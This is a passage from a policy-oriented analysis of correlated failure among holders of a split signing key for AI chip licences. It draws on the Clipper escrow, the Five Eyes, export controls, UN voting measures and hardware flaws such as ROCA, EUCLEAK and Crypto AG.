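Political ties are among the simplest reasons that key holders fail together. A single instruction can compromise two holders who answer to the same minister. Holders in different countries are harder to influence jointly, but a treaty, shared intelligence or dependence on a stronger country's protection can still lead them to act together. In the best-documented attempt to split a key under government control, a 1990s scheme for telephones, the designers gave both pieces to the same branch of the same government.

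### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with a court order listen in. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and anyone with that key could decrypt every call the phone made. The government therefore split each key between two escrow agents, which would store the pieces and release them only for a lawful wiretap. Denning and Smid describe the system from first-hand knowledge in *Key Escrowing Today*, since Smid managed it at NIST and Denning had reviewed its classified technology.

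The split was a 2-of-2 scheme based on exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. If the key is 1011 and the first piece is the random string 0110, the second piece is 1101. Applying exclusive-or to the two pieces gives back 1011, but either piece alone is consistent with every possible key. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, held one piece, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division held the other.

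Police who came across an encrypted call would use a decoder to read the chip's serial number. They would send that number to both agents, with a certificate that the wiretap was legal. Officers from each agency would then bring its piece of the key on a disk and load it into the decoder. The agents had no duty to check whether the certificate was true, so someone could have obtained both pieces with one convincing false certificate.

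The precautions against dishonest individuals were thorough. Officers from both agencies had to watch whenever technicians programmed chips. The agencies kept the pieces encrypted and in safes, and the officers who held them were not allowed to use a decoder to listen to calls, so a corrupt clerk at NIST would have got nothing useful.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had paid for, objected that corruption in the White House could spread to both agencies holding the key pieces, because everyone in the executive branch is in principle responsible to one authority, the President. The study recalled past attempts by the President's office to use the tax service against political enemies. Legal critics added that the rules for releasing the pieces were only directives from the Attorney General. A president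 could have had them rewritten in secret, and both agencies could then have handed over their pieces without breaking any rule.

With the illustrative figures from the nine-holder example, two independent holders with a 5% risk each would both be corrupted 0.25% of the time. If there is a 2% chance of an order that reaches both, and each holder's total risk stays at 5%, the chance that both are corrupted rises to about 2.1%, roughly eight times as high.

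The Treasury also had a conflict of interest, because it had law enforcement powers and could sometimes conduct wiretaps. Another key, common to all the chips, protected their serial numbers. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that the Justice Department had generated and held one half of this key, and that the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, had generated and held the other.

The National Research Council found a problem with each alternative. Judges would have had to rule on misuse by their own branch. Criminals might infiltrate a private escrow company or set one up. With government agents, voters could at least replace the government. NIST told the senators that officials were considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments as possible agents, but the FBI's 1995 list of requirements would have excluded the holders that an American order was least likely to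 reach. Agents for domestic products would have had to operate in the United States and could not have been foreign companies or foreign states.

The FBI favored executive agencies as key holders because it wanted keys within hours in a kidnapping or a terrorist threat. These agencies would respond quickly and were easier to stop from warning the target. But holders who respond quickly to one authority are correlated, and anyone who designs a panel for emergencies will also be tempted to choose them.

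### Orders that a holder may not disclose

A government can reach shares even when private companies hold them. The National Research Council noted that private escrow agents remain subject to the law of the country where they operate, and in several countries that law now allows secret orders for technical help.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 is one of the broadest compelled-assistance laws. An agency can issue a technical assistance notice, which requires a communications provider to give help it can already give. The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval, can issue a technical capability notice, which requires the provider to build a new capability. The Act forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness" in a form of electronic protection. Someone who discloses a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years. Australia can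 also use the notices to help enforce another country's laws against serious crimes, so a request from an allied government can lead to an Australian notice.

The British equivalent, also called a technical capability notice, comes from the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. A minister issues it with a judicial commissioner's approval, and the recipient needs permission to reveal that it exists. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had served one on Apple to get access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the order. American officials objected, and in August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Later reports described a new British order limited to British users.

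The other three members of the Five Eyes alliance have narrower legal powers. The United States attaches gag orders to national security letters, which demand customer records. New Zealand requires network operators to make their networks interceptable, and Canadian courts can order people to help carry out a warrant.

None of these laws mentions AI chips, and most of them apply to telecommunications or internet companies. The laws might cover the cloud company that runs a regulator's signing software but not the regulator's licensing office. If the holder is a government department, the government can simply instruct it.

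This kind of corruption harms a panel more when the order is secret than when it is open, because the other holders don't learn of it and so have no reason to refresh their shares or remove the compromised member. If four private holders are in one country, its government can serve all four with notices in a day, and each may believe it is the only recipient. Nine holders in nine countries would at least force an attacker to work through nine legal systems, unless some of the governments are willing to help each other.

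### Five Eyes and the UKUSA agreement

The Five Eyes are one example of governments that help each other in this way. They are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and their intelligence services have worked together since the 1940s. Their cooperation rests on a pact, signed on 5 March 1946, between the American and British signals intelligence agencies, which intercept communications and break codes. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) says the pact is still the foundation of the two countries' cooperation. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* lists Australia, Canada and New Zealand as the other "Second Parties".

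NSA's declassified *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) includes a revised text that the two agencies had informally agreed by October 1956. The text covers intercepted messages, codebreaking, translations and captured equipment. Each side must give the other all its raw intercepts and finished reports "continuously, currently, and without request". Either may withhold a method or technique when its special interests require, but it must describe what it withholds. Each needs the other's consent before dealing with outside countries on the subject.

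The agreement requires the parties to share information. It does not oblige one country to follow another's decisions, and either party can end it at any time by giving notice. The treaties that deal with military action also leave members some choice. NATO's Article 5, which covers three of the five, commits each member to help an ally under attack with such action as it "deems necessary".

Shared information can lead holders to the same wrong decision even if nobody orders them to agree. If five governments rely on one American intercept to judge whether a data centre abroad is training a dangerous model, an error in the intercept can mislead all five holders, and each might sincerely report that it had reached its own conclusion.

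Dependence is another route, and it also gives the stronger partner a threat to use. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* reports that European services still rely heavily on American technical collection, and that Washington paused battlefield intelligence for Ukraine in order to influence Kyiv's position in negotiations. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service has been looking for new partners to reduce her country's reliance on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). On a panel with all five countries, Washington could make the same threat to four other holders in one afternoon. (Allied services have also exploited shared equipment, as the CIA and West German intelligence did when they secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker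 Crypto AG.)

A designer can't count on finding such ties in public documents. Both governments had promised not to tell any third party about the agreement. Its existence leaked, but Newsday reports that Britain's signals agency did not officially acknowledge it until long afterward, in 2006.

If these five countries hold five seats on the 5-of-9 panel, they can sign or block anything they all agree on, whatever the other four holders want.

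### How often the five have disagreed

The five must all agree, though, because one refusal leaves them with four signatures. The alliance's record suggests that agreement on a contested question can't be assumed.

In 2003 the United States, Britain and Australia sent troops to invade Iraq, while Canada and New Zealand did not. All five had access to much of the same intelligence, and the United States badly wanted the other four's support. If they had split the same way on the panel, the American request would have received three signatures.

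New Zealand had refused on principle before. In 1985 its government turned away an American warship because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Washington suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand the following year and cut back some of the intelligence it supplied. New Zealand turned its policy into law in 1987 and has kept it since, while remaining in the Five Eyes.

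The dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, ended differently. Australia barred the company from its 5G mobile networks in August 2018. Britain decided in January 2020 to allow Huawei a limited role, then reversed itself that July after new American sanctions cast doubt on the company's supply of semiconductors. Canada announced its ban only in May 2022. A panel that needed signatures from all five governments would have waited almost four years after Australia's decision, but it would have got them. That matters for a key that may have to last as long as the chips do, because someone who fails to get a signature this year can ask again next year.

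Relations have been worse since 2025. GZERO Media describes a *Financial Times* report that Peter Navarro, an adviser to President Trump, wanted to expel Canada from the alliance; Navarro denied it. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), citing CBS News, reports that in July 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence barred the other four from seeing intelligence about peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Britain reportedly narrowed what it shares about suspected drug-smuggling boats after the United States began attacking them, and The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* suggests that Canada may have done the same. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, they appear to have carried out their plans without coordinating with allies in real time, according to the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing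 more than trust*. Larres's *Western intelligence cooperation is in crisis* (2026) concludes that the five no longer work together as closely as they did.

Just Security's account is more cautious, and probably closer to how the intelligence services see it. It compares intelligence sharing to a network of pipes and valves, in which a country closes one valve over one topic and leaves the rest open. Germany did this after the Snowden disclosures, when it halted some internet surveillance for the Americans and later resumed it under tighter rules. On this view, Britain's restriction on sharing intelligence for the boat strikes is weak evidence of how it would behave on another subject.

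In the same war, Britain faced something close to a real test of a key holder, because it had to give or refuse permission under pressure from its main ally. The United States asked to use British military bases, and Britain at first refused. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) dates Britain's agreement to 1 March, one day after the war began. The permission covered only a "specific and limited defensive purpose" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Ara's *Starmer hands over British bases in the face of repeated humiliations* (2026) reports that Britain extended the permission on 20 March to strikes on Iranian targets that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, hours after Trump had called NATO allies who stayed out of the war cowards.

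Chatham House's *Starmer's handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) describes Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as trying to meet Britain's obligations as an ally without being drawn into the war. It also notes that Britain had stood by Denmark shortly before, when Trump threatened to seize Greenland. Britain did not always side with the United States, then, but its refusal over the bases was brief, and its conditions loosened within three weeks. If a panel's safety depended on one ally's refusal, so short a delay would help only if the other holders noticed the pressure and did something about it.

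### Partial alignment on chip exports

Export controls on AI chips are even closer to what a panel would decide, and they involve allies outside the Five Eyes. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which covers events up to early 2025, compares the American controls with those of countries that make chips or chipmaking machines.

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan announced similar controls on equipment in March 2023, but Japan didn't begin enforcing them until July, and the Netherlands until September. In the meantime Chinese firms stocked up. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, with most of it coming from the Netherlands and Japan.

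The allied rules were also narrower. The American rules barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, but the Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict their own citizens in this way. The Netherlands and Japan did not blacklist particular Chinese companies either. American officials generally presume they will deny a licence for controlled chips, while Japan reportedly did not apply such a presumption to its equipment controls.

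CSIS finds that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain the gap, because both countries eventually acted under laws they already had. It leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance was to blame. China was also pressing the Dutch not to cooperate, and its ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that cooperation would have consequences. An ally on the panel could face pressure from both the United States and China at the same time.

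The United States can sometimes impose its export controls without an ally's agreement. Its foreign direct product rule applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, defined so broadly that practically every chip in the world qualifies. The December rules also restricted South Korean exports of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. A government with a holder on a key panel could therefore be independent of Washington while the company that maintains the holder's equipment has to obey American rules.

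### Correlation depends on the request

These cases are hard to reconcile with a single correlation figure for two allies, because allies agree on some requests and disagree on others. A designer therefore has to consider what the panel would be deciding.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests licences for chips exported to places where thieves or smugglers might divert them, but leaves open how several parties could issue licences jointly. Most American allies would probably find it easy to agree to shut down a smuggled cluster in a rival country. They would find it much harder to agree to shut down a data centre in London or Texas, because one country would lose income and perhaps military capability while the others lost little.

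Suppose each of the five allies would approve a request against a rival 90% of the time and a request against one of their own 50% of the time. Even if they decide separately, all five would approve the request against the rival 59% of the time and the request against the ally 3% of the time. If another ally such as Japan takes a sixth seat, a request can pass even if one ally refuses, and the figures rise to 89% and 11%.

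The request acts like a difficult input in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. An average over many kinds of request would hide the danger posed by someone who can choose the request.

Because unlicensed chips stop by default, holders who want to disable a rival's chips need only withhold enough signatures to block a license. A designer worried about the five allies might raise the threshold to seven of nine so that they can't sign alone, but Washington and any two allies could then cut off a rival's chips by refusing to sign.

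### Measuring alignment with United Nations votes

Political scientists have tried to measure how closely states align, mostly from votes in the UN General Assembly, where almost every country votes and the record is public. A common measure is S, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter introduced in *Tau-b or Not Tau-b* (1999), originally with alliance commitments in mind. For UN votes, let yes count as 1, abstention as 2 and no as 3. Then

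S = 1 − 2 × Σ wᵢ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / (2 × Σ wᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two states' votes on resolution i, wᵢ is the weight given to that resolution, and the 2 in the denominator is the largest possible distance between two votes. With equal weights, S is 1 minus the average distance. It runs from 1 for states that always vote alike to −1 for states that always vote on opposite sides.

Six contested votes between May 2024 and October 2025 show how S works. They were on Palestinian membership of the UN, Israel's occupation, the war in Ukraine, a ceasefire in Gaza, a two-state solution and the American embargo on Cuba. The United States voted no on all six. Britain and Canada abstained on Palestinian membership and the occupation and voted yes on the other four. Australia abstained on the occupation, China abstained on Ukraine, and both voted yes on the other five. The distances between Britain and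 the United States add up to 10, so S = 1 − 10/6, or −0.67.

| Pair | S | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| UK and Canada | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UK and Australia | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| UK and China | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| UK and US | −0.67 | 0 |
| US and China | −0.83 | 0 |

The last column corrects for a known weakness of S. Most states vote yes most of the time, so even unrelated states appear to agree. Frank Häge proposed chance-corrected scores for this reason in *Choice or Circumstance?* (2011). One of them, Cohen's kappa, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed average distance to the average distance expected if each state cast its same mix of votes at random. Australia and China have the same mix here, five yes votes and one abstention, so chance would put both at an average distance of 0.39 from Britain. Australia's actual distance is 0.17 and China's is 0.5. After the correction, Australia is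 still fairly close to Britain, while China agrees with it less than chance would predict. The correction fails for the United States, because a state that always votes the same way gets a score of 0 with any partner whose votes vary.

Six votes are far too few to describe a relationship, and a full session with dozens of recorded votes could give quite different scores. But scores from longer records can also be misleading because the agenda changes. If the Assembly holds more votes on Palestine one year, the United States will seem to drift away from its allies even if no government has changed its views.

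Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten addressed this in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). Their model gives each state i a position θ, its ideal point, in each year t, and treats its vote on resolution v as the result of a hidden score:

Zᵢᵥ = βᵥθᵢₜ + εᵢᵥ

Here βᵥ measures how strongly the resolution divides states along the main line of disagreement, and ε is random variation. Two cut-off values turn the score into a yes, an abstention or a no. Because the Assembly repeatedly passes some resolutions in nearly the same words, the model can hold their β and cut-offs fixed across years to separate a change in a state's position from a change in the agenda. The distance between two ideal points measures how far apart the states are, mainly in their attitude to the international order led by the United States.

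Ideal points are a clear improvement for studying diplomacy, but they are still based on votes that are poor evidence about key holders. General Assembly resolutions are mostly not binding, so a state can publicly vote against its protector with few consequences. The agenda often covers Palestine and nuclear disarmament, but not licences for AI chips. The votes are also public, so they do not show what a government does when a partner threatens it privately or when a gag order keeps its actions secret.

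Britain has shared intercepts with the United States for eighty years, and it opened its bases to American bombers five months after the last of the six votes above. Yet on those votes, it looks closer to China than to the United States. A designer who chose holders from countries with low S scores could easily put Britain and the United States on the panel as two independent holders.

Past responses to demanding requests are better evidence, because in each case a government had something to lose by saying no. The record covers who sent troops to Iraq, who banned Huawei and when, who followed the American chip controls, and how long a refusal over military bases lasted. It is short and hard to turn into an effective number of holders.

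## Holders that share hardware suppliers or cryptographic algorithms

Key holders who share equipment or cryptographic algorithms can fail together even if they are enemies, and they may never find out that it has happened. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and a designer would probably not count them as one bloc, but both bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, the Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned.

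### From the HSM down to the chip factory

A holder usually keeps its share in a hardware security module (HSM). Two holders can use different brands of HSM and still depend on the same parts. An HSM's manufacturer often buys the security chip from another company, and yet another company may own the factory that made the silicon. The chip has a circuit that supplies random numbers, and its firmware may include the chipmaker's own cryptographic library. The HSM runs a signature algorithm that a standards body approved.

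Few companies make HSMs. When the French firm Thales bought its rival Gemalto in 2019, the US Justice Department calculated that the two together sold about two thirds of the general-purpose HSMs in the United States. It made Thales sell one of the product lines, which now belongs to Entrust. Other large makers include Utimaco, IBM and Marvell. Renting an HSM from a cloud company doesn't necessarily widen the choice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all built HSM services on Marvell's hardware, so three holders who each rent from a different one could still rely on the same model of HSM.

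Certification further reduces the number of suppliers, because testing is slow and expensive, which discourages small makers. Governments and banks usually want an HSM that a laboratory has tested against the US standard FIPS 140 or the international Common Criteria. Under NIST's timetable, certificates for the older version, FIPS 140-2, lapsed for new purchases in September 2026, so a cautious buyer now has to choose among makers whose HSMs have passed FIPS 140-3.

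A handful of companies, including Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, make most of the security chips. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. The research firm TrendForce estimated that the Taiwanese company TSMC earned about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. Some security chip makers have their own factories, so they depend on TSMC less than that figure suggests. But TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and those are the chips that would check the licences.

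Random number generators are easy to overlook, but a predictable one compromises every key it helps to make. From 2006 to 2014, a NIST standard included a generator called Dual EC. Anyone who knew how two of its published constants were related could predict its output, and cryptographers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the constants might know this relationship. Any manufacturer that implemented Dual EC as specified would have reproduced the weakness.

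The table uses invented numbers of suppliers to show how this could affect a 5-of-9 panel whose members seem well separated. For each layer, suppose a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in the product of the supplier that serves the most holders, and can use it against every holder who has that product. The other holders keep their separate 5% risk.

| Layer | Suppliers on the panel | Holders sharing the busiest one | Chance of a breach through it |
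|---|---|---|---|
| HSM maker | 4 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Firmware library | 3 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Security chip and random number generator | 2 | 6 | 1% |
| Chip factory | 2 | 7 | 1% |
| Algorithm | 1 | 9 | 1% |

Together they put the chance of a breach at about 3.2%, almost 1,000 times the chance with independent holders. Giving every holder a different brand of HSM would remove only the smallest of the five risks.

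### Weak RSA keys from an Infineon library

A flaw in Infineon's firmware weakened identity cards, computers and security tokens around the world. An RSA key is made from two large secret prime numbers, and an Infineon library chose primes with a hidden structure. Every RSA key that an affected chip generated had this structure, even though the random number generator was working properly. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could use the structure to calculate the private key from the public one.

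The library had been in certified devices since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimates that a billion or more chips were affected. Anyone with an affected public key could attack it remotely, for up to about $40,000 in rented computing at the common 2048-bit length.

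Suppose a panel used multi-signatures, with a separate RSA key pair for each holder, and five of its nine holders had generated their keys on affected chips. Breaking all five keys would have cost an attacker at most about $200,000, and half that on average. If the panel had split a single RSA key that a dealer generated on an affected chip, an attacker could have recovered the whole key with one calculation costing $40,000 or less.

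Estonia had about 800,000 affected cards, held by more than half its population. People used them to sign documents and log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services. Chips with the same flaw were in identity documents in ten other places, including Slovakia, Taiwan, Brazil and Malaysia, whose governments had little in common politically.

Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but Estonia learned of it only in August, from the researchers. According to the Estonian Information System Authority, neither the vendor nor the international warning systems had alerted the country. A key holder's supplier could likewise know for six months that the holder's HSM is unsafe without telling them.

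Repairing the flaw also interrupted service, as a blocking failure would. In early November, Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which SC Magazine reports dated from October 2014 to October 2017. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) says that a month later cardholders had updated about 330,000 of them. If five of nine key holders had to withdraw their HSMs at once, the panel could not sign, and AI chips whose licences last only days would stop long before such a slow repair was finished.

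Estonia recovered as well as it did partly because its ID cards' firmware contained several cryptographic libraries, so the country could switch the cards from RSA to elliptic curves, a newer kind of public-key mathematics, without replacing them. Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company that worked on the repair, says that much of the time went into software development, testing and getting service providers' systems to support elliptic curves. In *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, Schneier (2017) quotes recommendations that the country depend less on one identity platform and plan for having to replace an algorithm.

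### Flaws that certification missed

Nemec and colleagues had suggested elliptic curves as one way for other owners of affected chips to avoid the weakness. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab reported a separate flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve code, which he named EUCLEAK. The time the chip took to produce a signature depended slightly on a secret number, and someone measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions could use this to recover the private key. The flaw was about fourteen years old and had gone undetected in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

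The flaw affected a wide range of devices that used Infineon's code, including most YubiKey 5 security tokens then in use and older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module. The total number of affected devices is not public. Because Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its tokens, owners could fix the problem only by buying new ones.

EUCLEAK was far less dangerous to a panel than ROCA, because an attacker needed physical access to each device, specialised skills and about €10,000 of equipment. EUCLEAK makes each holder easier to corrupt, but a thief would still have to get past five sets of guards to steal five shares. If it doubled every holder's risk from 5% to 10%, the chance of a breach on a 5-of-9 panel would rise from 0.0033% to 0.089%. A flaw like ROCA could corrupt five holders at once, so a designer who finds that several holders use the same chip needs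 to know whether an attacker must visit each one.

In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of Ledger, a French maker of hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, presented weaknesses in a certified HSM from one major manufacturer. They found that an attacker who could send commands to the HSM could take full control of it without logging in, extract every key it held, and install altered firmware that would survive later updates.

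They did not name the manufacturer, which issued a fix, so it is not public how many customers had the flaw or for how long. Most owners keep HSMs on protected internal networks, so an attacker would still need a way into each one. But once inside, the attacker could reuse the same method, and the HSM would no longer be a separate barrier. The altered firmware is a particular worry for a key that has to last for years, because an intruder could install it on one device after another until five were compromised, even if the holders refreshed their shares in the meantime.

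All these devices had certificates. An evaluation is good evidence that a laboratory looked for known kinds of attack, but it is little evidence of independence. If every holder insists on the same certificate, they may all buy from the same few makers and rely on the same laboratories to find flaws.

### Crypto AG

The flaws in the Infineon library and in Ledger's HSM were mistakes, but those in Crypto AG's machines were deliberate. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020, from internal histories of the operation, that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had bought the company in 1970. The BND sold its stake in 1993, but the CIA stayed until 2018. More than 120 countries bought the company's machines, including Iran, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican.

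Only Crypto AG's owners, and the agencies they shared the secret with, could exploit the weaknesses in its machines, and they did so for decades. About 40% of the foreign diplomatic messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from these machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought them because they distrusted the company's connections to the West.

Customers trusted Crypto AG largely because it was Swiss and Switzerland was neutral. A panel could make the same mistake by treating a supplier's neutral home country as evidence that its owner is neutral. The company also made secure versions for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest, so testing one customer's machine would not have shown whether another's was secure. Buying from a second Swiss company might not have helped either. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that a smaller competitor, Omnisec, had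 also sold manipulated devices.

Petrie proposes that inspectors look for hidden changes to AI chips by taking apart and photographing a random sample. This works well for large numbers of chips. If someone had altered 1% of a million chips, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The method works badly for key holders, who might buy only a few dozen HSMs between them. A supplier who knew which units were for the key holders could alter only those, so the holders would do better to buy ordinary stock without saying what it is for.

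### Why splitting a key cannot save a broken algorithm

Holders can use different HSMs, with chips from different factories, but all the shares of one key are for the same algorithm. An attacker who breaks that algorithm can calculate the key without obtaining a share from any holder.

In the small RSA example used earlier, the private number was 7 and the public numbers were 33 and 3. An attacker only needs to factor 33 into 3 × 11. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20, the number the holders were not supposed to learn. The private number is the one that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, and since 3 × 7 = 21, it is 7. The attacker now has the whole key, no matter how many pieces it was split into. Real RSA is safe only because nobody knows a fast way to factor a number hundreds of digits long.

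A broken algorithm affects every holder at once, so no choice of n or k reduces the risk. Holders can't block the attack by refusing to sign, because the attacker never asks them to. A forged licence would look exactly like a real one, so the holders might notice the forgery only if they compared the number of chips running with the number of licences they had issued.

Shamir's method remains secure in this situation because it doesn't depend on a calculation being hard. But a private signing key has a matching public key that contains enough information to determine it, so only the difficulty of that calculation protects the private key. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but the problem's difficulty remains an open question.

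### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers as well.

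On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these were not an "immediate and widespread threat". In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, published on 6 December, Constantin (2026) reports that the chief technical officer of Britain's cyber agency called the discovery new and valid.

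The best public clue to which algorithms are affected is the NSA's list of what operators should look for: elliptic curves other than two large ones, the common signature method EdDSA, and pairing-based cryptography, which also uses elliptic curves. RSA is not on the list. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst is less sure, because older NSA guidance already favored the larger curves and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without any discovery.

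Schneier later added in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. This makes Valsorda's reading more likely, though it is one anonymous report.

Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than the algorithm's design was meant to allow, even if the attack is still impractical. The best attack previously known on P-256 needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about eleven trillion years. If a new method needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the same computer would still take 40,000 years, but at 2⁸⁰ steps it would need only two weeks. Nothing public shows where in this range the new attack falls.

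The uncertainty matters a great deal to a panel because threshold signatures are easiest to build on elliptic curves. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) asks whether the weakness extends to FROST and BLS signatures, two popular choices for joint signing. Switching to a rival state's national standard may not avoid the problem, since China's SM2 uses a 256-bit elliptic curve and Russia's signature standard uses curves of 256 or 512 bits. If the weakness applies to such curves in general, Chinese and American holders could each insist on their own country's algorithm and still have both fail at the same time.

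The discovery also gave some governments an advantage over others. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. A government that could forge licences would not need a seat on the panel and would have good reason to let the other holders keep believing that their threshold protected them.

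Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the measure of readiness is now the ability to change algorithms rather than faith in any one of them. An AI chip with one public key and one checking algorithm built into its circuits cannot change algorithms. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature, and if someone broke the curve, the owner of every chip already sold could run it indefinitely on forged licences. The panel could not fix this by replacing its members or refreshing their shares.

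### Different makers for different holders

The obvious remedy for shared hardware is to give the holders different equipment. Suppose each maker has a 1% chance of a flaw that corrupts all its customers on the panel, in addition to each holder's separate 5% risk. If makers' flaws are independent of one another, the chance that five of nine holders fall is:

| Makers on the panel | Chance of a breach |
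|---|---|
| 1, supplying all nine holders | 1.0% |
| 3, supplying three holders each | 0.13% |
| 9, supplying one holder each | 0.008% |

Using three makers brings most of the benefit of hardware diversity. To survive the complete failure of any one maker, a 5-of-9 panel must have no more than four holders using the same maker, which requires at least three makers. A 7-of-9 panel would need at least five makers, because three holders can block it by withdrawing their HSMs for repair, so no maker can supply more than two. Five makers with suitable certificates may be hard to find, especially if some governments refuse to buy from certain makers.

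These figures also depend on the makers not sharing a component. If the nine brands all contain the same security chip, a 1% chance of a serious flaw in that chip brings the risk back to about 1%. A panel couldn't tell this from an HSM maker's name, so it would need each maker to disclose the chips, libraries and random number generators inside its product. The makers might refuse, or might not know.

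The messaging service Signal has tried spreading trust across hardware makers on a large scale. People who lose their phones need a way to recover a secret that unlocks their data, but Signal doesn't want to be able to read that secret. In 2024, engineers from Signal and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley described a system that splits the secret across three kinds of enclave, which are protected areas meant to hide data even from the computer's owner. One kind uses Intel processors, another uses AMD processors, and the third uses Amazon's Nitro system, each in a different company's cloud. Breaking one kind of enclave is therefore not enough to recover a secret.

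Recovery takes about a third of a second. The system costs about a quarter of a US cent per user per year, so diversity need not be expensive. Part of the system was already serving millions of users when the description appeared. Nine governments choosing HSMs would pay more, mostly for procurement and inspection.

Later research showed a limit to this approach, because Intel and AMD enclaves were less independent than having different makers suggested. In 2025 several teams found that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of both by tampering with or eavesdropping on the connection between processor and memory. The two companies had designed their processors separately, but both encrypted memory so that the same data written to the same location always produced the same output. As with EUCLEAK, an attacker would still have to get into two companies' data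 centres.

Using different hardware suppliers can make a panel less safe if some of them make weaker products. An attacker against a 5-of-9 panel needs only the five holders that are easiest to compromise, so replacing a well-studied HSM with an obscure, badly built one could make the attack easier. The gain from diversity has to be larger than the loss from using weaker equipment.

### Mixing algorithms in the chip

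Using different HSMs does not protect against a broken algorithm, so the remedy for that has to be in the AI chip, which does the checking. Petrie anticipated that a state might secretly know how to attack a common algorithm, and proposed giving the security blocks on a chip different designs. Some would check elliptic-curve signatures, some would use post-quantum algorithms, and some would use AES, a symmetric cipher that requires the block and the authoriser to hold the same secret key. The rest would use no cryptography.

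A block in the last group contains 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. To request a licence, it names 50 positions chosen at random, and the authoriser replies with the bits in those positions. Petrie estimates that about 100 monthly licences over five years would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who had recorded all of them would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and would have to guess the rest by trying about 2²⁵ combinations. If the block enforces a one-second wait between attempts, the guessing would take roughly a year and gain one month's licence.

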